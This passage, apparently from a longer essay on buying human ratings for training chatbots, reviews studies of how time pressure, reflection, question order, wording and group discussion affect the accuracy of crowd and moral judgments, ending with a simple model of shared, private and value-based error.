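The most impressive results for speed come from tasks where people recognize the answer almost at once. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) showed workers a stream of images for a tenth of a second each and asked them to press a key whenever they saw a particular thing, such as a dog. People took almost 0.4 seconds to react, so several more images had gone by before they pressed the key. In the instructions, the researchers reassured workers that some misses were expected.

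To recover the labels, the researchers showed each worker the same images in a different random order. A late keypress could refer to any of several neighbouring images, but the neighbours differed for each worker, so only the actual dog image was consistently among the candidates. A statistical model of reaction times then combined the keypresses, averaging out the errors caused by speed.

Five workers at this pace used half a second of labour per image, compared with 5.1 seconds for the conventional method of three workers going at their own speed. With both methods, 97% of the images labelled as matches were matches, but the fast method found 81% of all matches and the conventional method found 96%. In a test with ten fast workers, the fast method also found 96%, using about a fifth of the conventional labour time. It was about ten times faster than the conventional method for spotting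 positive tweets (a quarter of a second each) and articles on a given topic (two seconds for about 105 words), and six times faster for spotting synonyms.

Workers still shared some errors. Of the matching images that the fast workers missed, 72% were atypical examples of their category. Krishna and colleagues warn that a collection of dog pictures made this way would contain plenty of labradors and few otterhounds. When workers had to react to images *without* a dog, they caught only 31% at full speed and had to slow down to half a second per image to catch 90%. People notice a dog quickly, but they have to search the whole picture to be sure there isn't one. Krishna and colleagues could accept missed images because unlabelled pictures are plentiful and they could label more, but a buyer who needs a verdict on one particular answer can't replace it with an easier one.

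Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) asked in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* how many untrained workers it takes to match an expert. They set no time limit, so the workers, though low-paid, were not necessarily hurried. On one task, ten workers each compared thirty pairs of words, and all finished within eleven minutes of the posting, so none averaged more than 22 seconds a pair. In the main test, ten workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. The researchers averaged the ratings of small groups and checked how well these averages agreed with the ratings of a panel of experts.

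On average, four workers agreed with the panel as well as a single expert did. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven, surprise took nine, and for fear even ten fell just short. Since each added worker brought the average closer to the experts, much of the workers' error must have differed from one worker to the next. But when ten workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, their majority vote was only 89.7% accurate, while earlier studies had put agreement between experts at 91% to 96%.

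Ten workers can also correct an expert. Asked which sense of "president" a text used, they disagreed with the official answer on only one of 177 examples. They voted nine to one against it, and the official answer was wrong. Snow and colleagues also trained simple programs to predict the emotion in new headlines. For five of the seven ratings, a program that learned from one untrained worker's label per headline beat one that learned from a single expert's labels. They suggest that even experts have strong individual biases, which labels from several workers partly even out. This supports using many people, whether or not they work quickly.

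### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

*Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) uses six types of problem on which first impressions mislead people. One is the Linda problem. Linda is a bright, outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Many people rate "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller" because it fits her description better, although the first statement can't be true unless the second is.

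The study had 1,706 participants and varied the instructions without imposing deadlines:

| Instruction | Typical time per problem | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Give the first answer that comes to mind | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| Give your best answer | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Reflect before answering | 41 seconds | 61.6% |

Hurrying people lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, while slowing them down raised it by 2.7, a difference that was statistically significant in only some of the analyses. So most of the gap between hurried and slowed people came from giving people less time than they would naturally take. A buyer of ratings may get most of the benefit of paying for extra reflection just by not rushing raters.

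Knowledge mattered more than time. Someone who doesn't know a rule can spend extra time applying the wrong idea. At least a day before giving participants the tempting problems, Lawson and colleagues tested whether they could apply the relevant rules to plain versions. One asked about the chance that a car is green, that it has Bluetooth speakers, and that it has both. Among people who received no special instruction about speed, those who got both plain versions of a rule right solved 68.5% of the matching tempting problems, compared with 26.5% for those who got neither right. People who know the rules may differ in other ways, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for scores on tests of reflection and numeracy.

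Extra time can also improve individual answers without changing the result of a vote. In a pilot, Lawson and colleagues asked how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Of the people told to answer fast, 22% got it right, compared with 35% of those told to reflect. If most of the others said 10 cents, the most popular answer was wrong in both groups.

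The researchers chose these problems because they mislead people, and they caution that many real situations are different. The study is good evidence that time pressure makes people more likely to fall for a tempting wrong answer when there is one, but it doesn't show how many items in a given labelling job have such an answer.

### Finding the answer in a long text

Rating a long chatbot answer is more like taking a reading test than solving a puzzle. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish et al., 2021) is such a test, built from articles and stories of 1,500 to 6,000 words, with four possible answers to each question. Quick readers could study the question for as long as they liked, then had 45 seconds to search the text and answer. They were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 91.2% for unhurried readers.

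Five readers answered each question under a time limit, and the researchers classed it as hard if at least three got it wrong. Of the 6,737 questions, 49.9% were hard. When three new readers answered a sample of the questions without a time limit, their majority answer was right on 89% of the hard ones.

Pang and colleagues paid the question writers a bonus of $1.20 for each question that most quick readers got wrong and most unhurried readers got right, so the 49.9% does not estimate how common such questions are in ordinary work. The researchers also counted blank answers as wrong. Quick readers improved with practice, from 39.5% correct in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned better ways to search.

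Five readers are also too few to classify a question reliably. If every question were equally difficult and readers erred independently, at 48.2% accuracy at least three of five would be wrong on 53% of the questions. The classification does partly reflect difficulty, since the new readers did better on the easy questions, at 97%. But the share of hard questions doesn't by itself show that quick readers tend to get the same questions wrong.

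The accuracy figures also don't show that a large crowd of quick readers would choose wrongly. Suppose 31% of quick readers find the right passage and the rest pick one of the four options at random. The correct answer then gets 48% of the votes and each wrong one about 17%, so a large crowd chooses correctly almost every time. If the readers who miss the passage mostly fall for the same plausible wrong answer, the crowd can choose wrongly. The question writers were encouraged to make their wrong answers tempting, but the accuracy figures fit either pattern.

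The quick readers saved less time than one would expect from the 45-second limit. They spent a little over a minute on each question, including the time to read it. The unhurried readers took 50 to 60 minutes to read an article and answer its twenty questions. That is only two and a half to three minutes per question, because one careful reading of a text serves every question about it.

### What makes hurried people err together

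These experiments suggest first checking whether people notice the decisive evidence at once. People can easily recognize a labrador in a tenth of a second. They need longer to recognize a rare breed, notice that something is missing from a picture, or find one sentence in a six-thousand-word story, and a time limit makes many of them miss the same thing.

When most people miss the evidence, the result of a majority vote depends on how they choose without it. If they guess blindly among four options, their votes scatter, and the majority vote can still pick the right answer. A tempting wrong answer, like the option that better fits Linda's description, draws them to the same mistake. With only two options, as in a preference label, all wrong votes go to the same answer. Blind guesses split evenly, but even a slight shared preference for the worse answer can outweigh the few people who found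 the evidence.

How much averaging helps also depends on whether people draw on the same information. People date historical events from differing memories, which may be why averaging removed more than half of the error in that study. Everyone who judges a photograph sees the same picture, and football forecasters rely on many of the same team reputations. Errors in football forecasts were highly correlated even among people with unlimited time, so time pressure could not make them much less independent.

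Raters who lack the knowledge a question requires may make the same error whether they answer quickly or slowly. Someone buying ratings would then do better to let raters look things up, or to hire people who know the subject, than to pay the same raters to think for longer.

Anyone paying for ratings can test a task on a few dozen items with known answers and measure how much the error falls as raters are added. Increasing the number of fast raters from 5 to 48 cut the error on dates by 30%, from 118 years to 82, but increasing it from 5 to 30 cut the error on body weights by only 3%, from 34.6 pounds to 33.5. On a task like estimating body weights, nearly all the money spent on raters after the fifth is wasted.

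## Errors under time pressure on moral questions

Moral questions, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge to save five other people, have no established correct answers, so researchers can't measure a hurried crowd's error on them as they can for historical dates or body weights. They can only measure how far the hurried crowd's answers differ from those of an unhurried crowd.

### Error without an answer key

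Suppose researchers split a large group in half at random. A share *q* of one half says yes to a moral question when hurried, and a share *p* of the other half says yes after reflection. Individual differences average out in large groups, so the gap *q* − *p* measures how far hurry shifts answers in a common direction. The subtraction cancels any mistake that people make at both speeds.

Careless answering also produces a gap between quick and reflective answers. If a fifth of hurried people press a key at random, 90% support falls to 82% and 10% support rises to 18%. Random answers pull every share towards 50% but never past it, so the majority answer stays the same in a large enough crowd. Averaging fails more seriously when hurry pushes people towards one answer. A usable test is therefore whether quick answers differ from reflective ones in a consistent direction that random answering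 can't explain.

Calling a quick answer an error because it differs from the reflective one assumes that the reflective answer is better. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, criticizes the assumption that slow, effortful reasoning is correct by definition. Some biases, such as the effect of question order, can also survive reflection. But the case for quick ratings is that their average comes close to what the same people would judge on reflection, and a consistent gap between the two counts against that claim whether or not reflection improves people's judgment.

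### Five moral questions, one quick answer

The clearest departure comes from an experiment with extremely short time limits. In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, Acierno and colleagues (2022) gave 584 people in the United States 12 short stories with 20 actions each. In one story, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class and realizes just before serving it that it contains nuts, which one child is allergic to. The actions were ordinary (serve ice cream instead), immoral (lie that the cake is nut-free), irrational (postpone the party for a month), improbable (discover a nut-free cake in the house) or impossible (zap the nuts from the cake).

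Each person answered the same yes-or-no question about every action. Depending on the group, the question was whether the action would be morally acceptable, should be allowed, would be approved of, would be okay, or should be done. The 322 people in the fast condition had 1.55 seconds per action. The other 262 had no time limit and were told to reflect carefully.

These questions differ in meaning, since an action can be acceptable without being what Emily should do. To test whether people told them apart, the researchers calculated the share of yes answers to each question for each action, and correlated these shares across actions for all ten pairs of questions. Over all 240 actions, the average correlation was 0.970 for fast answers and 0.885 for slower ones. For the immoral actions alone, it was 0.829 for fast answers and 0.226 for slower ones. Squaring the last two figures gives a rough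 estimate that fast answers to one question account for about 69% of the variation in answers to another, and slower answers for about 5%.

Neither random key presses nor a general inclination to say no explains why the correlations were higher under time pressure, since random presses would lower them and a general inclination to say no would leave them unchanged. Acierno and colleagues conclude that hurried people apply one default judgment to all five questions and distinguish between them only with more time. But the drop to 0.226 may overstate the change. If the shares of yes answers for immoral actions are close together when people answer more slowly, chance differences between groups could lower the correlation considerably.

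The default judgment is also recognizably biased. Hurried people were more likely to rule out improbable, irrational and impossible actions, most clearly the improbable ones. Few people would dispute that the slower answer is better for a harmless action such as finding a nut-free cake in the house. Judgments of immoral actions did not become harsher or milder on average.

To explain the pattern, the researchers asked another 192 people whether the same actions were possible. They compared the fast answers about possibility with the moral judgments for each combination of moral question and type of action. The fast moral judgments were significantly correlated with those answers in 21 of the 25 combinations, and the slower ones in 11. People in a hurry seem to judge whether Emily may do something partly by whether she could do it.

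This is good evidence of shared error, but it doesn't show how strongly individual raters' errors are correlated. The published correlations are calculated across questions, using averages of roughly sixty people's answers. Such averages can correlate at 0.97 even if the answers of any two people correlate at only 0.35. A buyer therefore can't use 0.97 to calculate the effective number of raters.

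The experiment also provides little evidence about time limits measured in minutes, because both groups gave quick ratings by the standards of commercial labelling. A session took about fifteen minutes, or less than four seconds per action, and the researchers counted every answer that took 1.55 seconds or more as slow.

### Sacrificing one person to save several

Most other experiments use dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. Psychologists call approving the killing the utilitarian answer and refusing the deontological one. An influential theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene predicts that hurried people will refuse more often, because an emotional reaction against harming someone comes first and people need time and effort to override it.

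Two small experiments support the prediction. In the first, reported in Suter and Hertwig's *Time and moral judgment* (2011), 67 psychology students took about 27 seconds on average to read each dilemma. The hurried group then had 8 seconds to answer and used less than 3, while the other group had to deliberate for three minutes. The groups' answers differed only on three "high-conflict" dilemmas, in which someone uses direct force on a victim to save others, such as by throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. On these dilemmas, the hurried students refused to use force 52% of the time and the others 31%.

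The second experiment, with 80 students, replaced the time limits with instructions to answer intuitively or to deliberate. On the same three dilemmas, students told to answer intuitively refused 50% of the time, and those told to deliberate refused 32% of the time. The students who deliberated took only 12 seconds on average, yet they refused about as often as those who had to spend three minutes. Another group answered intuitively after a three-minute distraction and refused 31% of the time. If the effect is real, a brief pause may be enough to remove it, even without conscious reasoning. But each group had only 33 to 40 students.

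A much larger experiment didn't confirm Greene's prediction. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, studied more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, of whom 1,102 took part in the test of time pressure. About half had at most 35 seconds to answer each dilemma, and the other half had to wait at least 35 seconds before answering. Hurried people gave the utilitarian answer 48.6% of the time, and those who had to wait gave it 45.3% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction from the one Greene predicted.

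The results for single dilemmas are more informative:

| Is it right to … | Yes, within 35 seconds | Yes, after at least 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| divert a trolley from five workmen to one? | 66% | 59% |
| push a stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley? | 25% | 15% |
| divert deadly fumes from three patients to one? | 59% | 55% |
| throw a dying passenger out of a lifeboat? | 46% | 51% |

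Tinghög and colleagues conclude that time pressure had no general effect, but averaging over dilemmas understates the problem for someone collecting ratings. Time pressure raised approval in three dilemmas and lowered it in the fourth, so pooling them partly cancels the shifts. Collecting more hurried ratings on any one dilemma would not remove its shift. The typical gap between approval with and without time pressure (the square root of the mean squared difference) is about 7 percentage points, or about 6 after subtracting what chance would produce in groups of this size.

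Random answering could explain the footbridge result, where approval moved towards 50%, but not the trolley result, where it moved away from 50%. Both differences were statistically significant. The lifeboat difference was borderline, and the fumes difference could easily be due to chance. None of the shifts would matter much in a vote, because hurried and unhurried majorities agree on the first three dilemmas and both groups are close to evenly split on the lifeboat.

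The hurried participants in the two studies had similar amounts of time, since Suter and Hertwig's students needed about 30 seconds to read and answer. In the lifeboat dilemma, one of Suter and Hertwig's three high-conflict dilemmas, Tinghög's hurried participants were somewhat more reluctant to approve of the sacrifice, as Greene's theory predicts. The footbridge dilemma also involves using direct force on someone to save others, yet hurry made Tinghög's participants more willing to push, which contradicts any theory that hurry always strengthens the reaction against harm.

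The wider literature is also divided. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) lists studies that manipulated people's time, attention or style of thinking. Twelve found the pattern that Greene's theory predicts and ten did not. The paper's own eight studies found that people who reason well, or like to, give more utilitarian answers. That is a difference between people, so it doesn't show that giving the same person more time has the same effect. In Tinghög's experiments, men gave the utilitarian answer 53% of the time and women 44%, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between the hurried and unhurried groups. Replacing a mixed crowd with a few slow judges could therefore change the result just by changing who answers.

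### Slips at the wheel

In one moral task, some errors can be identified with near certainty. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) had people drive a virtual car towards two obstacles, one in each lane, and choose which to hit. The obstacles included objects, animals and people, and drivers had either one second or four to decide. In some trials one lane was empty, so hitting the only obstacle was almost certainly a slip. Drivers hit it in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds and 12.0% when they had one.

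The design implies roughly a hundred trials with an empty lane at each speed, so the fourfold increase is from three slips to about a dozen. Still, the other choices also fit the explanation that drivers slip more under time pressure. Sütfeld and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much drivers valued each obstacle, and the range of values was only half as wide when drivers had one second. Slips would narrow the range by pulling all choices towards even odds. If 12% of lane choices are slips, an obstacle that 90% of drivers mean to spare survives only about 80% of the time. A majority still spares it, so a crowd would reach the same decision.

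With four seconds, drivers were somewhat reluctant to leave their lane, which affected the result mainly when the two obstacles were of similar value. With one second, they were as likely to make a mistake by changing lanes as by staying put. In this task, then, time pressure mostly added errors that drivers did not share, and the extra three seconds allowed a shared bias towards inaction to appear.

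The researchers noticed another possible bias. When the choice was between a man and a woman, drivers sacrificed the man in four of five cases when they had four seconds to decide, and in three of seven when they had one second. The researchers suggest that the wish to choose in a socially acceptable way takes time to affect people's decisions, but caution that there were far too few cases to establish this.

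### When a fast answer is only an easy one

Some early evidence for Greene's theory came from people who answered at their own pace. In dilemmas like the footbridge, those who refused tended to answer faster than those who approved, which suggested that refusal was intuitive and approval took reasoning. But people also answer quickly when a choice is easy for them.

Suppose ten people consider the footbridge dilemma. Eight find pushing clearly wrong and refuse after four seconds. The other two are torn, and after ten seconds one refuses and one approves. Refusals take 4.7 seconds on average and the approval takes ten, even if everyone reasoned in the same way. In a dilemma where most people find the killing clearly justified, approvals would be faster for the same reason and would look intuitive.

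In a model by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay, response time depends on how strongly a dilemma discourages the utilitarian answer and how readily a person accepts harm for a greater good. People for whom the two balance answer slowly, and everyone else quickly gives either the utilitarian answer or the opposite one. Their 2017 meta-analysis covered response times from 26 data sets. According to *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas* (Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo, 2019), the meta-analysis favours this model over Greene's.

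Rosas and colleagues tested the idea by varying the strength of the reasons for killing. In the weakest case, the killing saved five people. In one of the strongest, the victim was also guilty and was threatening the lives of five others. Among 80 students in Bogotá, response speed was unrelated to approval across all cases. But people who approved more took longer to answer in the weakest case, while people who approved less took longer in the case with the guilty victim. People also reported less inner conflict when they chose "totally wrong" or "totally right" than when they chose a qualified answer.

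Sorting existing ratings by speed has the same problem, because the fast ones come disproportionately from easy items and from people with settled views. Their quality therefore doesn't show how a deadline would affect the rest, and discarding them could remove some of the most reliable judgments. Even Acierno's experiment is partly affected, because the researchers classified answers by how long people actually took. A judgment someone found easy could count as fast even if that person had unlimited time. An analysis by assigned group gave similar results, but it still left out the unhurried group's fastest answers.

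Another approach is to ask the same person twice. In *The intuitive greater good* (2019), Bago and De Neys report four studies in which people first answered under time pressure while doing a distracting task, then answered again with as much time as they wanted. Most of those who gave the utilitarian answer after reflection had already given it the first time, though some had switched to it.

This weakens the claim that reflection systematically reverses first reactions, but it may understate the effect of time, since people who have just committed to an answer may want to stay consistent. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene agrees that De Neys makes a compelling case against the idea that fast and slow processes compete in these dilemmas. He still holds that distinct emotional and rational responses conflict, relying mainly on studies of people with brain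 damage.

### Helping, cheating and punishing

*The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* (Zhang and Huang, 2026) reports a very large shift outside the trolley dilemmas. In the experiment, 150 Chinese students considered 30 everyday situations in which helping someone in danger meant abandoning an important task of their own. They chose to help 34% of the time with no time limit, 62% with 3 seconds to decide and 69% with 1.9 seconds. Time pressure reversed the majority choice, which random answering alone could not have done because it would not raise the share above 50%.

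In a second experiment, with 120 other students, the person in need was a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger. Helping again rose under time pressure, but by less than in the first experiment. With a 1.9-second limit, it rose from 19% to 35% for strangers and from 91% to 98% for friends. The size of the first result needs confirmation, partly because the reported effect size for the main test is 0.34, while the test statistic implies about 0.70. The situations were also hypothetical. When Tinghög's participants chose between keeping real money and giving it to charity, they gave 44% of the time with a 7-second limit and 46% after waiting at least 7 seconds.

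Two experiments from 2012, with 72 people each, found that people cheated more under time pressure. *Does Honesty Require Time?* describes a repeat of one of them with 428 people, in which time pressure didn't increase cheating. The data were 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it had one. However, the procedure differed from the original in one important respect.

The results for punishment are more like Acierno's, in which time pressure led participants to treat different questions alike. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024), people could punish a partner after a game in which each player either cooperated with or exploited the other. Under time pressure, they used less of the punishment that promotes cooperation and became more inclined to punish regardless of what had happened in the game, so they distinguished less between cases that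 call for different responses.

### Direction, size and time scale

The direction in which time pressure shifts moral judgments depends on the question, so these experiments do not support a general rule that it makes people more deontological, more selfish or more generous. On some tasks, most of the added error seems to differ from person to person rather than being shared. There is better evidence that very fast answers rely on a crude shared impression and miss distinctions that people make a few seconds later.

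How much a shift caused by time pressure matters depends on the number of raters. Suppose a 35-second limit moves the share of yes answers by 6 percentage points, as Tinghög's figures suggest. On a question that divides people evenly, chance variation in the average is larger than this shift until about seventy people have answered. A buyer with ten raters per item would therefore gain more from adding quick raters than from removing the effect of hurry. If the shift is 20 points, as in Suter and Hertwig's high-conflict dilemmas, it exceeds chance variation once seven people have answered.

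The largest shifts came from limits of about 1 to 8 seconds, some of which started only after people had read the question. None of the experiments compares three minutes with twenty, which is closer to the choice a buyer of ratings faces. Their dilemmas also state all the relevant facts in a short paragraph, so participants had nothing to look up. A rater judging a chatbot's medical advice may need the extra minutes to check the dose, and trolley experiments can't measure the value of that check.

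## Whether deliberated judgments are a sound standard

The experiments on moral questions compared hurried answers with unhurried ones. Unhurried answers are a sound standard only if extra time improves judgment. Extra time may instead leave arbitrary influences in place or introduce new ones, in which case a buyer who pays for it gets little in return.

### Philosophers and the order of the cases

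If practice in reflection protects people from arbitrary influences, it should protect professional philosophers best. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented moral dilemmas in different orders to philosophers, academics from other fields and people outside academia. One pair of dilemmas, from the trolley problem, involved diverting the trolley (Switch) and pushing someone in front of it (Push). The order in which a person reads about the two acts presumably doesn't affect whether they are equally bad. Yet 54% of the philosophers rated them equally when they saw Switch first, and 73% did when they saw Push first. Among people outside academia, 53% and 68% did.

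The order of the cases also affected which principles the philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, which would make pushing worse than switching. Rini reports in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that about two thirds of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the cases in one order, and fewer than a third after another. Non-philosophers showed no such change. Training seems to have helped the philosophers keep their principles consistent with judgments that the order had already influenced.

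*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger experiment on whether reflection helps. The researchers recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides, other versions of each case and other ways of describing it. These participants had to wait 15 seconds after reading before answering, and could take as long as they liked. Their median time on the first dilemma was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for the others.

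Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. The Switch case averaged 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it followed a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the trolley's path. Neither philosophical training nor the instruction to reflect detectably reduced this order effect.

Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants instead read about the same programmes described by the number of deaths. Philosophers chose the gamble 32% of the time when the text counted lives saved and 79% when it counted deaths. The other academics chose it 43% and 83% of the time. A majority vote among any number of these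 people would reverse with the wording. Reflection made no detectable difference here either.

Some of this may not be a mistake. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than saving exactly 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then matter just as much in a second scenario, but people's second answers moved towards those the earlier wording had encouraged.

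Reflection did change people's answers. Of those told to reflect, 39% rated the two trolley cases equally, compared with 54% of the rest. As in Acierno's experiment, people who took longer drew more distinctions, but the order of the cases still affected their answers.

The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Its power calculations imply that it would very probably have detected a fall in the order effect from about 30 percentage points to 12, but could easily have missed a fall to about 20. Also, 98 seconds is much closer to a quick rating than to twenty minutes with access to the facts.

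Shuffling the items separately for each rater is a cheaper way to reduce order effects than paying for reflection. If every rater sees the items in the same order, they all share the error it causes. If the orders differ, the effect varies between raters and much of it averages out. Wording effects are harder to fix, because someone has to choose the words, and nothing shows that the midpoint between 32% and 79% is the right answer.

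### Stable opinions and Rawls's conditions

Rini objects that the 2012 experiment didn't test the judgments philosophers rely on. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for years should repeat a settled opinion, so the philosophers whose answers shifted probably didn't have one. They were also a minority, as the order of the cases appears to have changed the answers of 42% of the philosophers, and 34% of the ethics specialists, on whether they endorsed the doctrine of double effect. Rini argues that these were fleeting reactions, which Rawls's requirements of certainty and stability would exclude. In 1951 Rawls also excluded all judgments about hypothetical cases, though he later dropped that rule.

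The 2015 experiment partly answers this objection. In it, 40% of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem and the doctrine, and the order effect was no smaller among them. Unless these philosophers misunderstood the question, people are poor judges of which of their opinions are stable. A buyer can't identify considered judgments just by asking raters how settled their views are.

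Extra time can directly help meet only one of Rawls's conditions, a careful inquiry into the facts, and only if raters can look things up and learn how each side sees the case. Pay rules determine whether a rater gains or loses by a verdict, and the choice of items determines whether the cases are familiar and involve a real conflict of interests. Extra time does not guarantee certainty, stability or an intuitive verdict, which are the remaining three conditions.

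### Reasons that come after the verdict

A more general doubt is that extra time may not change people's judgments. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that moral judgments usually come from quick, automatic intuitions, and that people construct their reasoning afterwards. If so, a rater given twenty minutes may spend most of that time justifying an answer reached in seconds. The label would then be the same as a quick rater's, though the explanation would be more impressive.

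The philosophers who adjusted their principles to fit their verdicts in 2012 seem to illustrate this. But that result did not recur in 2015, when 59% endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the Switch case first and 62% endorsed it after the reverse order.

There is also evidence that reasoning can change the verdict itself. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments in which thinking about reasons made people more likely to oppose actions that cause harm and to support actions that prevent it. In the third experiment, people who thought about their intuitions instead showed no similar change, so extra time alone doesn't explain the effect. If reasoning only defended existing verdicts, they would not have changed. But Haidt says that reasoning *usually* comes after the verdict, which is compatible with a few experiments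 in which it came first.

Asking people to explain their opinions also does not guarantee more settled answers. In the survey experiment *Does reason giving affect political attitudes*, some respondents gave reasons before stating their opinions on six issues in British politics. This had very little effect on how stable, polarized or ideologically consistent their opinions were.

### When analysing a preference makes it worse

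Analysing reasons may even make judgments worse. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Before rating them, some wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated decision. The ratings of students who hadn't analysed their reasons correlated at 0.55 with the rankings of trained experts, compared with 0.11 for those who had. A second study, with 243 students choosing college courses, also found that analysis moved people away from expert opinion.

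One explanation is that people give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is. If many raters find the same features easy to describe, they make the same error. A rater who has to justify a preference between two chatbot answers might give too much weight to their length or number of headings.

The jam experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out that most students had to taste all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they may have been working from confused memories. In an early version, five people explained their reaction to each jam right after tasting it and agreed with the experts more closely, but that is too few people to settle anything. The students' ratings also fitted the reasons they gave. Since liking a jam is a matter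 of taste, it isn't clear that a student who disagreed with the experts had made a mistake.

Evidence for the broader idea that people decide better without conscious thought is weak. In an early experiment, 60% of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after a distracting task, compared with 25% after deliberating. Many researchers could not reproduce the effect. The MIT Press Reader describes a later experiment with almost 400 people in which about 60% chose the best option whether they deliberated, answered at once or did something else first. These experiments often made people deliberate from memory, so they are a poor model of a rater who can reread both answers.

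Deliberation may also make people less consistent. *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) reports five experiments in which people who deliberated about their preferences evaluated things less consistently than people who didn't. The paper's explanation is that deliberation leads people to weight information inconsistently. If those inconsistencies differ from person to person, averaging would reduce them, but averaging three deliberated judgments would reduce them less than averaging thirty.

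A buyer who wants reasons as well as ratings can easily record each rating before asking for the reasons. This prevents the request from altering the rating, but it also gives up any benefit from having the rater think the reasons through first.

### Discussion in small groups

In Haidt's theory, other people do more than private reasoning to change a person's moral judgments. Someone reflecting alone can easily miss a weakness in an argument that another person would notice at once. The best-known evidence that discussion improves on averaging individual answers comes from factual questions.

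In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of 5,180 people questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People first answered alone, then agreed on an answer in groups of five after about a minute of discussion. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of initial answers.

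Individual errors almost entirely cancel out in an average of thousands of answers, so four groups could beat that average only because discussion had reduced the error people shared. The discussion also cost little. Twenty people talking for one minute use twenty paid minutes, the same as one rater deliberating alone for twenty minutes, although the group members also need time to give their initial answers.

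Social influence can also harm group judgment. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) let 144 students revise their answers to factual questions after seeing what others had said. The answers moved closer together without the average becoming more accurate, and the students became more confident. They saw one another's numbers but didn't exchange arguments, which may explain why their results differed from those of Navajas's groups. Copying can spread errors, though people can also share errors without any contact, as the analytical judges who dated historical events did.

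On political and moral questions, discussion can push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) asked small groups of liberals in one Colorado city and conservatives in another to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in anonymous statements, and opinions within each group varied less.

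When a group deliberates about a fact, such as the height of a building, one person who knows the answer can correct four who don't. On a question of values, a like-minded group may hear many arguments for one side and few for the other, so its members end up more confident without learning what the other side would say. Averaging the judgments of several groups doesn't remove this bias if they all lean the same way.

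Navajas's result therefore supports discussion mainly for the factual part of a rating, such as whether an answer contains an invented date. The groups should work separately so that one group's mistake doesn't spread to the others. For questions of values, a buyer should mix people with different views and record each person's opinion before and after the discussion. Otherwise a consensus may hide that one member gave in.

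### Disagreement that is not error

So far, differences in values have counted as mistakes in the equation for the error of an average. But a system meant to learn what people value should also learn how their values differ.

Suppose a buyer wants to estimate the average score that a whole population would give on reflection. An individual rater can then miss this target for a reason that isn't an error, namely that the rater's values differ from the average. Write *D* for the mean square of that difference. If the *n* raters are a random sample of the population and their values are unrelated to their mistakes,

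mean squared error = *S* + (*V* + *D*)/*n*

*S* is still the mean square of the shared error, and *V* that of the private error. More time may reduce both, but it shouldn't reduce *D*, and only adding people makes the average more representative.

This can reverse the result of the earlier example, in which sixty paid minutes were spent on one item and three twenty-minute judgments had a smaller error than thirty two-minute ratings (0.40 against 0.62). If *D* is 1.5, so that people's reflective scores typically differ from the average by about 1.2 points out of ten, the error is 0.90 for the three judgments and 0.67 for the thirty ratings. The errors are equal when *D* is about 0.72, a typical difference of 0.85 points. On questions where people's values differ by more than that, the quick ratings give the better estimate, even though they contain five times as much shared error.

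An average can hide disagreement. If half the population would rate an answer 9 and the other half would rate it 3, the average is 6, a score nobody would give. Anyone who wants to study the disagreement has to keep the individual ratings and needs enough of them to see a pattern.

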